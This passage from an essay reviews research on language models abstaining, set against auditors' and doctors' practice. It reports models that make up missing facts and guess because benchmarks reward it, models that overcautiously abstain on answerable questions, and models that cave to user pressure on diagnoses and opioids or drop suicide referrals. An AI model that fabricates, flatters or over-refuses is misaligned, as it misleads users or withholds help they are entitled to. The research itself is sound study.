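None of these experiments gave a model the chance to check on a patient later. Flathers and colleagues sent each question as a single message, with no conversation before or after it. They point out that consumer chatbots add memory and often web search, so the products people use may behave differently. A chatbot with memory could recognise someone who comes back with the same cough, whereas a new doctor might mistake the return visit for a first one. To check on someone who hasn't come back, the chatbot would also have to contact them first.

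Narrower medical systems can have a formal way of giving no result. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. If the photographs are good enough, the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or, when the result is reassuring, another screening in 12 months. Otherwise, it gives no result. The software is used in a clinic, where staff can retake the photographs and call the patient back a year later.

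## Training and scoring language models to say "I don't know"

Models that rarely choose "I don't know" in medical tests may have learned from other tests that this answer never improves their score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds experiments and a more detailed remedy. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

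### Why models guess

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This works well for patterns, such as spelling, and for facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries. Birthdays have no pattern, so if someone's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model learns what a birthday looks like but may not reliably learn that one. For an idealised version of this case, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

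Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. But they choose between versions of a model by comparing test scores, and most tests give points only for right answers. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives marks out of ten for replies to real users' requests. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help would score 3 or 4, and a fair reply that contains made-up facts would score 5 or 6.

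Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it guessed less, and probably not because it was less able to answer correctly.

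### Taking points off for wrong answers

The remedy is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence target of 75%, a right answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure gains 0.6. For any target *t*, the penalty is *t* / (1 − *t*), so a 50% target needs a penalty of 1 and a 90% target needs a penalty of 9. This is Chow's cost rule in the form of a marking scheme. Some human exams use the same idea, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

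With a penalty of 3, GPT-5-mini's original answers would score about −46 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's about −210. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would score 0 and beat them both. (Neither model knew about the penalty when it gave those answers.)

Stating the penalty makes the test fairer, because if it is left unstated, a bold model and a cautious one could each be right for some penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating it also makes the test less realistic. People who ask a chatbot about a cough don't give it a confidence target, so the model has to judge how much harm a wrong answer could do.

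Auditing rules are stricter than this marking scheme. A model that guesses a birthday correctly gets full marks, but an auditor who gives a clean opinion on stock that nobody checked breaks the rules even if all of it turns out to be in the warehouse.

A test that penalised unsupported opinions, as auditors do, would have to score the grounds for an answer as well as the answer. The Colorado unemployment study came close to this by counting only "inconclusive" as correct when a critical fact was missing.

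### Four models in February 2026

Kalai and colleagues also gave SimpleQA to four leading models from different companies and tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The percentages below were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
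|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy, but second if models lose a point for each error. It then scores 7 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 for GPT-5 and 2 for Grok 4.

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the marking scheme, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

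The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. Newer models may have improved, but these four answered too often even when told the exact penalty for an error, so changing a test's instructions is unlikely to be enough unless developers also train models for the new scoring.

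### AbstentionBench

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the test can't show how models handle questions that don't. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, put together more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too much. The questions are of six kinds:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
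- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
- the background leaves out a necessary fact
- the question itself is unclear

In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the other questions by deleting all but the final sentence of maths and science problems.

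A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and was right on 88% of a sample that people also labelled. The definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers, so it covers some replies that professionals would call hedged or qualified opinions.

The researchers tested 20 models from around the time of GPT-4o and o1. The models' scores for abstaining ranged from nearly perfect, on questions about things nobody can know, to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1, for example, abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

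Two models trained to reason step by step before answering abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in maths and science. This was the most surprising result, because such training might be expected to help a model notice that a fact is missing. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate but generally worse at abstaining.

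Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general rule, and a later study only partly supports it. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on AbstentionBench before and after standard training in mathematical reasoning. The F1 score is high only if a model abstains on most unanswerable questions and rarely on others. Training lowered this score from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt invited the model to abstain, but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 with an ordinary prompt. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always make abstention worse, though here it made the model less responsive to an invitation to abstain.

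The same researchers gained a further 5.6 points by first training the model to compare pairs of worked solutions and pick the more trustworthy one. This also slightly improved its maths.

### Searching for an answer that doesn't exist

An auditor who lacks evidence looks for more. Many chatbots can similarly search the web, but searching can also lead a model to answer questions it should decline. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models a balanced set of answerable and unanswerable questions, with and without search. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

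More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, though one of them improved slightly. So for most models, search helped much more than it hurt on this test.

The harm is easier to see in particular kinds of question, such as ambiguous ones. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, so the right response is to ask which. A search will find many pages about Tbilisi, but they don't show that the user meant the country. When o4-mini could make more searches, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, but its abstention kept getting worse. Models abstained more when the search results included a page indicating that the question had no answer. Such pages are probably rare, because few people write about questions that have no known answer.

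### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

In one test problem, a payphone call lasts 36 minutes and the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem doesn't give the opening rate, so the total price can't be calculated. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that reasoning models often identify the missing rate within a few sentences, then assume one and give an exact price. One small model, Qwen3-4B, still made up an answer more than 40% of the time when its reasoning had explicitly identified a missing fact.

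Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside ten fairly small models. A model scores every possible first word before it produces one. The researchers compared the highest-scoring word that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring word that would begin an abstention. The difference between the two scores predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in about 98% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

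A language model processes a question in a series of layers. In these models, parts of the earlier layers built up a bias towards answering. Other parts pushed towards abstaining, but they acted later and were often too weak to reverse it. The researchers trained a small separate program to decide from the activity of these parts whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12 percentage points more often than the model's own.

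At least some small models, then, already contain some information about whether a question is answerable, but it has too little influence on their replies. Training may not have to teach a model to detect unanswerable questions from scratch.

### Rewarding abstention during training

The most direct approach is to apply the marking scheme during training. An existing method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a fixed confidence target of 50%. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question:

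1. The model tries the same question eight times.
2. Another model marks each attempt +1, 0 or −1.
3. The training program compares each mark with the average of the eight. It makes attempts with above-average marks more likely in future and those with below-average marks less likely.
4. TIAR ignores the abstentions and works out *q*, the share of the remaining attempts that were right. It then adds 1 − 2*q* to the score of each abstention and leaves the other scores alone.

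Suppose the model attempts a hard question and an easy question eight times each, and abstains twice on each. Of the six remaining answers, one is right on the hard question and five are right on the easy one; the rest are wrong. After the usual scaling, the scores from step 3 would be roughly as follows.

| | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Wrong answer | −0.7 | −2.1 |
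| Abstention, before TIAR | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Abstention, after TIAR | +1.4 | −1.4 |

The fixed marks already favour abstaining on the hard question, and TIAR roughly doubles the effect. It makes the change after the comparison with the average because a higher mark for abstaining in step 2 would raise the average on hard questions, which would weaken the reward for the rare right answers. When the researchers tried the higher mark in step 2, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points.

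TIAR beat the fixed marks on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 groups of questions, with almost the same average accuracy. That is close to an even split, and the researchers ran the training only once, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. The abstract also reports the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but the results section lists fewer. This experiment is weak evidence that adjusting for difficulty helps, although the idea seems sensible.

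### One payphone problem and too much caution

Li and Gu trained models on the payphone problem alone. They made a frozen copy of the model and gave it a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The original model attempted the problem 32 times without the instruction. At each point in each attempt, the training program compared the two models' probabilities for the next word and adjusted the original to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. After ten rounds, they tested the model on 744 other questions.

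| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions it abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The training carried over to history and graduate-level science. This is easier to explain if the model could already detect missing facts and only had to learn to act on them than if it had learned something about payphones. The method worked less well on a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, which ended up slightly worse than the same model given only the instruction.

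The training also made the model too cautious. Compared with the original, the trained model handled about 158 more unanswerable questions correctly but got about 12 fewer answerable ones right. More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, which favored the trained model. If fewer than about 8% of the questions people really ask are unanswerable, the trained model would handle fewer questions correctly overall than the original. It could still be the better choice if a made-up answer does much more harm than a needless "I don't know".

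Other methods can make models more overcautious. Pan and colleagues also tested a model trained on pairs of replies in which "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer. Its accuracy on one group of questions was 69.6%, compared with at least 87% for models trained in other ways, because it abstained on questions it could have answered.

Training a model to abstain more or less often could also affect its safety. Lim and colleagues found that abstention and the refusal of harmful requests are distinct inside models, but that changing one can affect the other. Li and Gu report that their training left refusals intact. Developers who change how a model abstains should therefore test its refusals again, even if the training material had nothing to do with safety.

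### Leaving the decision outside the model

A model trained to abstain has its level of caution built in, which is awkward if one customer wants help with a pub quiz and another with drug doses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, propose a method called TAPS, which separates answering from deciding whether to answer:

1. Train the model only to be right, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".
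2. For each new question, let the model produce an answer.
3. Have a separate program estimate how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers' main version reads this from activity inside the model.
4. Withhold the answer if the estimate is below a threshold, which the operator can change at any time.

Step 1 encourages the guessing that Kalai and colleagues warn about, but it does less harm here because a bad guess should never reach the user.

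The researchers compared methods at equal coverage because a model can usually raise its accuracy just by answering fewer questions. TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain. It beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

The greater advantage of TAPS is that an operator can control how often the model answers just by changing the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed the share of questions it answered.

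The study also raises doubts about what models learn when they are trained to abstain. About 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the model had got wrong before training. A good outside estimate of confidence, applied to the untrained model, did just as well. TruthRL made fewer errors mainly because training had made it better at answering.

TAPS works best with access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use only the text of the model's reasoning. They compiled 102 phrases that tend to appear when a problem lacks information, such as "impossible to determine". The operator runs the model on questions known to be answerable and records the highest density these phrases reach in each piece of reasoning. The operator then sets a threshold that only, say,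 5% of those questions exceed. If the density goes above the threshold on a new question, the system stops the reasoning and can then abstain or ask the user for clarification.

This limits needless stops to about 5% of answerable questions, as long as those questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The operator doesn't have to anticipate every way a question could be defective, just as a doctor can know how long an ordinary cough lasts without listing every serious illness.

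### What an abstention should contain

For all of these scores, a bare "I don't know" is usually as good as a more helpful abstention. It is much less useful to the dog's owner, who could get any of these replies:

- **A bare abstention.** "I don't know how much to give her."
- **A clarifying question.** "How much does she weigh?"
- **A statement of what is missing.** "The dose depends on her weight, which your vet should have on file."
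- **A conditional answer.** "Multiply her weight in kilograms by five to get the dose in milligrams."

Asking for the weight is best if the owner is still there and has scales. Telling the owner that the weight is missing works even if they have to leave the conversation to find out. The conditional answer resembles a lawyer's opinion with a stated assumption, and it is possible only because nothing else is missing.

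Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained models to explain why they abstained, in an assistant for merchants on Shopify, the online shopping platform. A coordinating model passes each merchant's request to a smaller, specialised model. If the smaller model can't handle the request, it has to give one of four reasons and a short explanation.

| Reason | What the explanation contains | A sensible next step |
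|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | What is unclear | Ask the merchant which meaning they intended |
| Information is missing | Which information | Ask for it |
| The model lacks the capability | Which function it doesn't support | Tell the merchant, or try another method |
| The request went to the wrong model | Which model should handle it | Pass it on |

To produce training examples, the researchers had several large models label real requests, and kept an abstention label only if all the models agreed on the reason. This gave them 1,086 abstentions among nearly 14,000 examples. After training, the smaller models handled 78.9% of requests correctly, up from 68.5%.

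Better abstention may not explain all of the 10.4-point gain. The gain amounts to about 416 of the 4,000 evaluation requests, only 476 of which called for abstention. Unless the untrained models failed nearly all of those 476, some of the gain must have come from better answers to ordinary requests.

The four reasons cover most of what an auditor or a GP would want to tell a client, including who could help instead. They are more useful to the coordinating model than a confidence score because each points to a different next step. SPEC's list of missing facts likewise shows what to do next on an unemployment claim. But EARS has no category for questions that depend on future events or on an unsettled rule. For example, a merchant's question about whether a new product will still be selling in six months is clear, but no other model can answer it. A useful reply would be closer to watchful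 waiting, giving a date to look again and the sales figures that would settle the question.

### What OpenAI's rules ask for

According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gave only a vague ranking, in which a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Nearly any level of caution fits this ranking. If a right answer scores 1 point, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −0.1, a model should answer whenever it is more than about 9% sure. If a wrong answer scores −9 instead, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

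The professional norms cited in the October 2026 revision could be stricter than the ranking, since an auditor needs evidence as well as a good chance of being right. But professions differ on what to do when the grounds are weak. Given a 60% chance of being right, a tax lawyer might write "more likely than not", a doctor might suggest waiting two weeks, and an auditor would not give a clean opinion. A model that follows professional norms therefore first has to work out which profession's norms apply to the question.

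## How people respond when an adviser withholds an opinion

After an auditor disclaims an opinion, the wholesaler with the burned stock might ask its suppliers for copies of the lost invoices, or it might look for another auditor. The disclaimer does some good only if the wholesaler tries to replace the missing evidence. People have a similar choice when an AI system abstains, and asking again takes them a few seconds.

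### An experiment with financial advice

In a preregistered online experiment published in October 2026, Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI abstain makes people more or less willing to take its later advice. They recruited 600 people and analysed responses from the 455 who passed checks on attention and on understanding the instructions. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Every decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

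The researchers randomly assigned 213 of these people to an AI that advised on every decision, and 242 to one that withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session, displaying only "No advice available." At the same stage, the first AI twice recommended one of two good options to people who might already have chosen the other. All the advice in both groups was sound.

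For the last two decisions in both groups, the AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to it.

| Accepted the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

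The "experts" were people who rated their own financial skills highly, and may have included few professionals. Participants' responses to abstention seem to have depended on how skilled they thought they were, since how well they chose before seeing any advice made no detectable difference.

The difference between the two rows is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall among everyone else could be. The self-rated experts were only about a quarter of the sample, so the two effects nearly cancel out. A company that tested abstention on all its users at once could easily conclude that it made no difference.

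### The effort of weighing advice

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own view. Confident people have to decide each time whether to trust the AI or themselves, and an abstention spares them that decision. Less confident people find the financial question itself hard, and when the AI abstains, they have to answer it without help. On a five-point scale of mental burden, self-rated experts averaged 2.14 with the abstaining AI and 2.64 with the one that did not abstain. Everyone else averaged 2.81 with both.

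Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it caused a rise. Early in the session, self-rated experts who made a poor first choice accepted correction about equally often in both groups (61% and 57%). Later, they accepted it 67% of the time from the AI that sometimes abstained, but only 41% of the time from the one that always advised.

Effort explains only a small part of this difference, though. The researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15. They also measured the burden after the decisions, and people who had argued with the AI throughout may have remembered the session as more tiring. The AI that always advised may also have annoyed confident people by contradicting them more often. The researchers found no sign of this, but they had too few self-rated experts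 in that group to rule out a modest effect.

### What random abstention can't show

The AI abstained at random so that the researchers could isolate the experience of not getting advice. They told participants, falsely, that it would advise when its input was likely to help.

A system that abstained for good reasons would hold back its worst advice, so the rest would deserve more trust. But it would also abstain on the hardest questions, where less confident people most want help, and they might become even less willing to listen. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. The abstentions it tested also came with no reason or next step.

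Accepting more advice was harmless here because the advice was always sound. If an AI is often wrong, a novice may be better off becoming a little more sceptical of it.

### Satisfaction with wrong answers

People often prefer a wrong answer to no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 general questions with prepared AI responses. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. The other four groups saw either two or four abstentions, with or without a short reason, and the remaining responses were split evenly between right and wrong answers.

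In all four groups, people were most satisfied with right answers, then with wrong ones, and least with abstentions. They rated abstentions without a reason about 1.2 out of 5. When the AI abstained twice, adding a reason, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9. When it abstained four times, a reason raised the score only to 1.4, a gain that could be due to chance.

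Participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, but by only about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and the average for a wrong answer works out at roughly 3.1. Many presumably thought the wrong answer might be right, so the result doesn't prove that people knowingly prefer false answers.

Participants did not find the AI's answers more credible when it sometimes abstained. They were right not to, because half of its answers were wrong however often it abstained. As in the financial experiment, the abstentions contained no information about the rest of the advice. People could reasonably trust a system's other answers more only after seeing it abstain and learning that its abstentions were well judged.

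The low satisfaction could still affect training. Nahar and colleagues point out that developers train models on user ratings, which could reward guessing just as tests do.

### Disclaimers that readers ignore or find reassuring

Chatbots can avoid annoying people by answering with a warning instead of abstaining, although many now seldom add one. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) studied such warnings in August 2026. The 52 participants each read about ten short texts on finance, health or AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in ordinary or bold type, or a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5.

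For the texts about AI, the banner scored 3.11, almost the same as the 3.12 for no disclaimer. Across all three subjects, the banner scored 3.26 and bold type at the end scored 3.40, but the differences between placements could easily be due to chance.

Participants gave a missing disclaimer an influence score of 3.12, which suggests that many weren't answering the question Todkar meant to ask, since a missing disclaimer can't influence anyone. The study also doesn't report whether people trusted a text less when it carried a disclaimer, which would be a better test. Its 52 participants were mostly well educated and rated themselves, so it can't establish that banners don't work.

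Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty. One said the AI seemed aware of its limitations, which made them more confident in the information. Todkar doesn't say how common this was, but it is a plausible reaction to boilerplate, because readers still get an answer and the warning makes its source look careful. An auditor's disclaimer replaces the opinion, so it can't reassure readers in quite the same way.

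### Do companies shop for audit opinions?

A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can hire another auditor. Early US studies concluded that switching was futile, because the new auditor's first opinion was generally no more favorable than the old auditor's last one. Lennox (2002) argues in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* that this is the wrong comparison.

Suppose 100 struggling companies each had a 30% chance of an unfavourable opinion last year. Their finances have since got worse, so the chance is now 50% if they keep their auditors and 30% if they switch. If they all switch, about 30 will get unfavourable opinions instead of about 50. But comparing the two years would show no benefit from switching, because the expected number last year was also 30.

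Lennox therefore used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed. He predicted how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable opinion from its current auditor and from a new one, and found that companies tended to pick the more lenient auditor. He estimates that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals by American companies between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals also came later in the reporting year than others, perhaps because the company was waiting to see what its auditor would conclude, or wanted to leave the next one less time to find problems. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) had found the same behaviour in Britain.

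The 17% figure is a statistical estimate of motives that no company would admit to, and it is nearly thirty years old. It also covers unfavourable opinions in general, not just disclaimers. Disclaimers are probably too rare among listed companies for anyone to measure separately how often they lead to opinion shopping.

Later studies used the same method to look for subtler forms of opinion shopping. *Do audit clients successfully engage in opinion shopping?* found that companies, especially important clients, can get a more favorable opinion by changing the partner in charge while staying with the same firm. The companies that succeeded had less reliable earnings figures. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that after changing auditors, companies more often revised their accounting estimates in ways that raised profits, and those that did were more likely to have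 to correct their accounts later.

But some companies have good reason to seek a second opinion. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined American companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm between 2000 and 2017. Moving helped them avoid audit warnings that they might go out of business. The companies that avoided a warning this way were more often at low risk of bankruptcy, tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, and later reported more reliable earnings, so many had probably left an overcautious auditor.

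### Rules against opinion shopping

American rules rely mainly on disclosure. When Lennox described them in 2002, a listed company that changed its audit firm had to promptly disclose the change, along with any disagreements with the old auditor and any modified opinions in the previous two years. It also had to say whether its audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) had approved the change. The departing auditor had to notify the SEC separately, so the company couldn't keep quiet. Lennox cites earlier research in which share prices fell after companies disclosed a disagreement.

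At that time British companies didn't have to tell the stock exchange when they changed auditors, yet Lennox found opinion shopping in both countries. Disclosure evidently doesn't stop opinion shopping, although there might be more of it without disclosure. A notice about a new audit firm also wouldn't show that a company had moved to a different partner or office within the same firm.

Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of an auditor's dismissal when Lennox's model indicated opinion shopping. However, independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out.

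A stronger rule would take the choice of auditor away from the client, as PSAA does for most English councils.

### Suggesting an answer to a model that has abstained

When a chatbot declines to answer, the user can suggest an answer and see whether it agrees. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, using 17 models and three sets of medical questions. Each model first chose between one wrong answer and "None of the above". If it chose "None of the above", the researchers offered it another answer and asked it to stick with its choice or switch. The results below are for complicated real cases.

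| | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 47.7% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.2 could usually tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Qwen 3 apparently couldn't, and its agreement was worth nothing.

Even GPT-5.2's agreement is weak evidence if the user is mostly guessing. If 10% of users' suggestions are right, a suggestion that GPT-5.2 switches to has about a 34% chance of being correct, compared with 14% for the average model. A patient who hears "yes, that fits" after an abstention would probably assume a much higher chance.

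In a longer version of the test, the researchers offered one wrong answer after another. GPT-5.2 stuck with "None of the above" throughout in 49% of the real cases, and the average model did so in 20%. Guo and colleagues probably used the wrong baseline when they described this as a steep fall from what the models did when they saw all the options at once. The starting figures in their table are identical to the models' scores for finding the right answer when it was listed. The switching rates above don't have this problem, because they cover only cases in which the model first chose "None of the above".

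These results may not apply to "I don't know". When challenged, a model might be more or less likely to change that answer than a judgment such as "None of the above".

### Insisting and asking again

Newer models resist pressure better on questions that nobody can answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models a question, then insisted three times on a particular answer, which was wrong if the question had a known answer. The table shows how often the models ended up endorsing that answer, excluding conversations in which they endorsed it from the start.

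| Type of question | Endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Disputed policies | 13.1% |
| Hard logic puzzles | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The second row is the closest to a withheld opinion. The 8% is far below the rates for medical suggestions, probably because the quantity is obviously unknown, whereas a suggested diagnosis may well be right. Yang and colleagues also used more recent models, though with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

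On the puzzles, models gave in to the user 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves and 3.5% when they could. They gave in mostly when they couldn't check the user's claim, which is also when they had most reason to abstain. The two models retested at maximum reasoning never gave in on the hard puzzles. Plain repetition worked slightly better than false arguments or emotional appeals.

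Insisting can backfire. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when the evidence didn't settle a question, one model abstained 41 percentage points more often if the user insisted, and another 21 points more often. But the user had asked the models to confirm a claim, so some of these abstentions may just have been replies that they couldn't confirm it.

Abstentions looked much more fragile in a small test in *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a model 60 medical exam questions that came with an image, such as an X-ray, but replaced the image with a blank. The model was allowed to abstain, and did so on six questions in one run and four in another under the same conditions. The researchers then challenged it for up to ten turns. In the first run, they claimed that three specialists agreed on a particular answer.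 In the second, they only asked whether the model was sure and told it to reconsider. The model gave up every abstention in both runs. It gave up answers based on a real image just as readily, so the weakness wasn't specific to abstaining.

Models also yield to pressure after advising against a test or treatment. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed AI doctors for unnecessary tests and treatments. When the patients appealed to fear, the models agreed to opioids for back pain 22% of the time and to a brain scan for a headache 51% of the time. Doctors who choose watchful waiting face the same pressure.

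Chatbots can also stop referring users to a person. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in conversations where a user had suicidal thoughts and turned down suggestions to seek outside help. Eight of the chatbots stopped making these suggestions after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all conversations, 27% still included a referral after the tenth refusal. Repeating the same phone number ten times may not be the best care, but a chatbot should not permanently stop offering referrals to someone in danger because they declined once.

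### The cost of asking again

Changing auditors to get a different opinion takes effort. The UK Competition Commission's *Switching costs* lists the time managers spend choosing a new auditor and teaching it about the business, and the difficulty of fitting the change into the annual reporting cycle. An American listed company also has to announce the change, and investors can compare the new opinion with the old one.

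A chatbot user faces none of these obstacles. If a model abstains 90% of the time on a question it can't answer, and each new conversation is independent of the last, someone who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, the responses are probably more alike, which would lower the chance, but the user can also reword the question or try another company's model.

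When an AI gives an opinion after declining four times, the answer looks like any other. If the user forwards it to a business partner, the partner won't know that the AI had declined. The user may not give the abstentions much weight either, since it is easy to assume the earlier questions were badly worded.

An adviser who first declined to give an opinion is sometimes right to give one when asked again, but only if the request contains new information. If a dog's owner comes back with the dog's weight, a model should tell the owner the dose, and a model that still abstained would be useless. An auditor can reasonably change an opinion when the missing invoices turn up, but not because the client has asked five times.

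## Liability, independence and evidence: how an AI's position differs from a professional's

A lawyer who keeps saying no to a persistent client has reasons that a chatbot lacks. The client could sue over a baseless opinion, and the state could take away the lawyer's licence. A pending American lawsuit suggests what can happen without these pressures. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the claims of the insurer, Nippon Life. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim and signed a release. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release ruled out reopening the case. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT agreed that she had. She then fired her lawyers and, Nippon says, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which contained a made-up citation.

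A second lawyer would probably have asked to read the release before criticising the first lawyer's advice. ChatGPT could have asked for it too, but nobody could have disciplined it for not asking.

### Why clients can rely on professional advice

People consult professionals for knowledge they lack, so they can't easily judge the advice they get. *Artificial Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) explains how the law makes up for this. The state licenses professionals before they advise anyone. They owe their clients loyalty and care, and clients can sue them for malpractice if the advice falls below the profession's standard.

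Liability rules make a withheld opinion believable. An auditor who disclaims an opinion may lose a client, but one who gives a clean opinion without evidence risks a lawsuit. Malpractice law also gives some protection to advisers who express careful doubt, because it compares them with competent colleagues. If most careful doctors would have waited two weeks before investigating a cough, a doctor who did the same has a good defence even if the patient turns out to be seriously ill.

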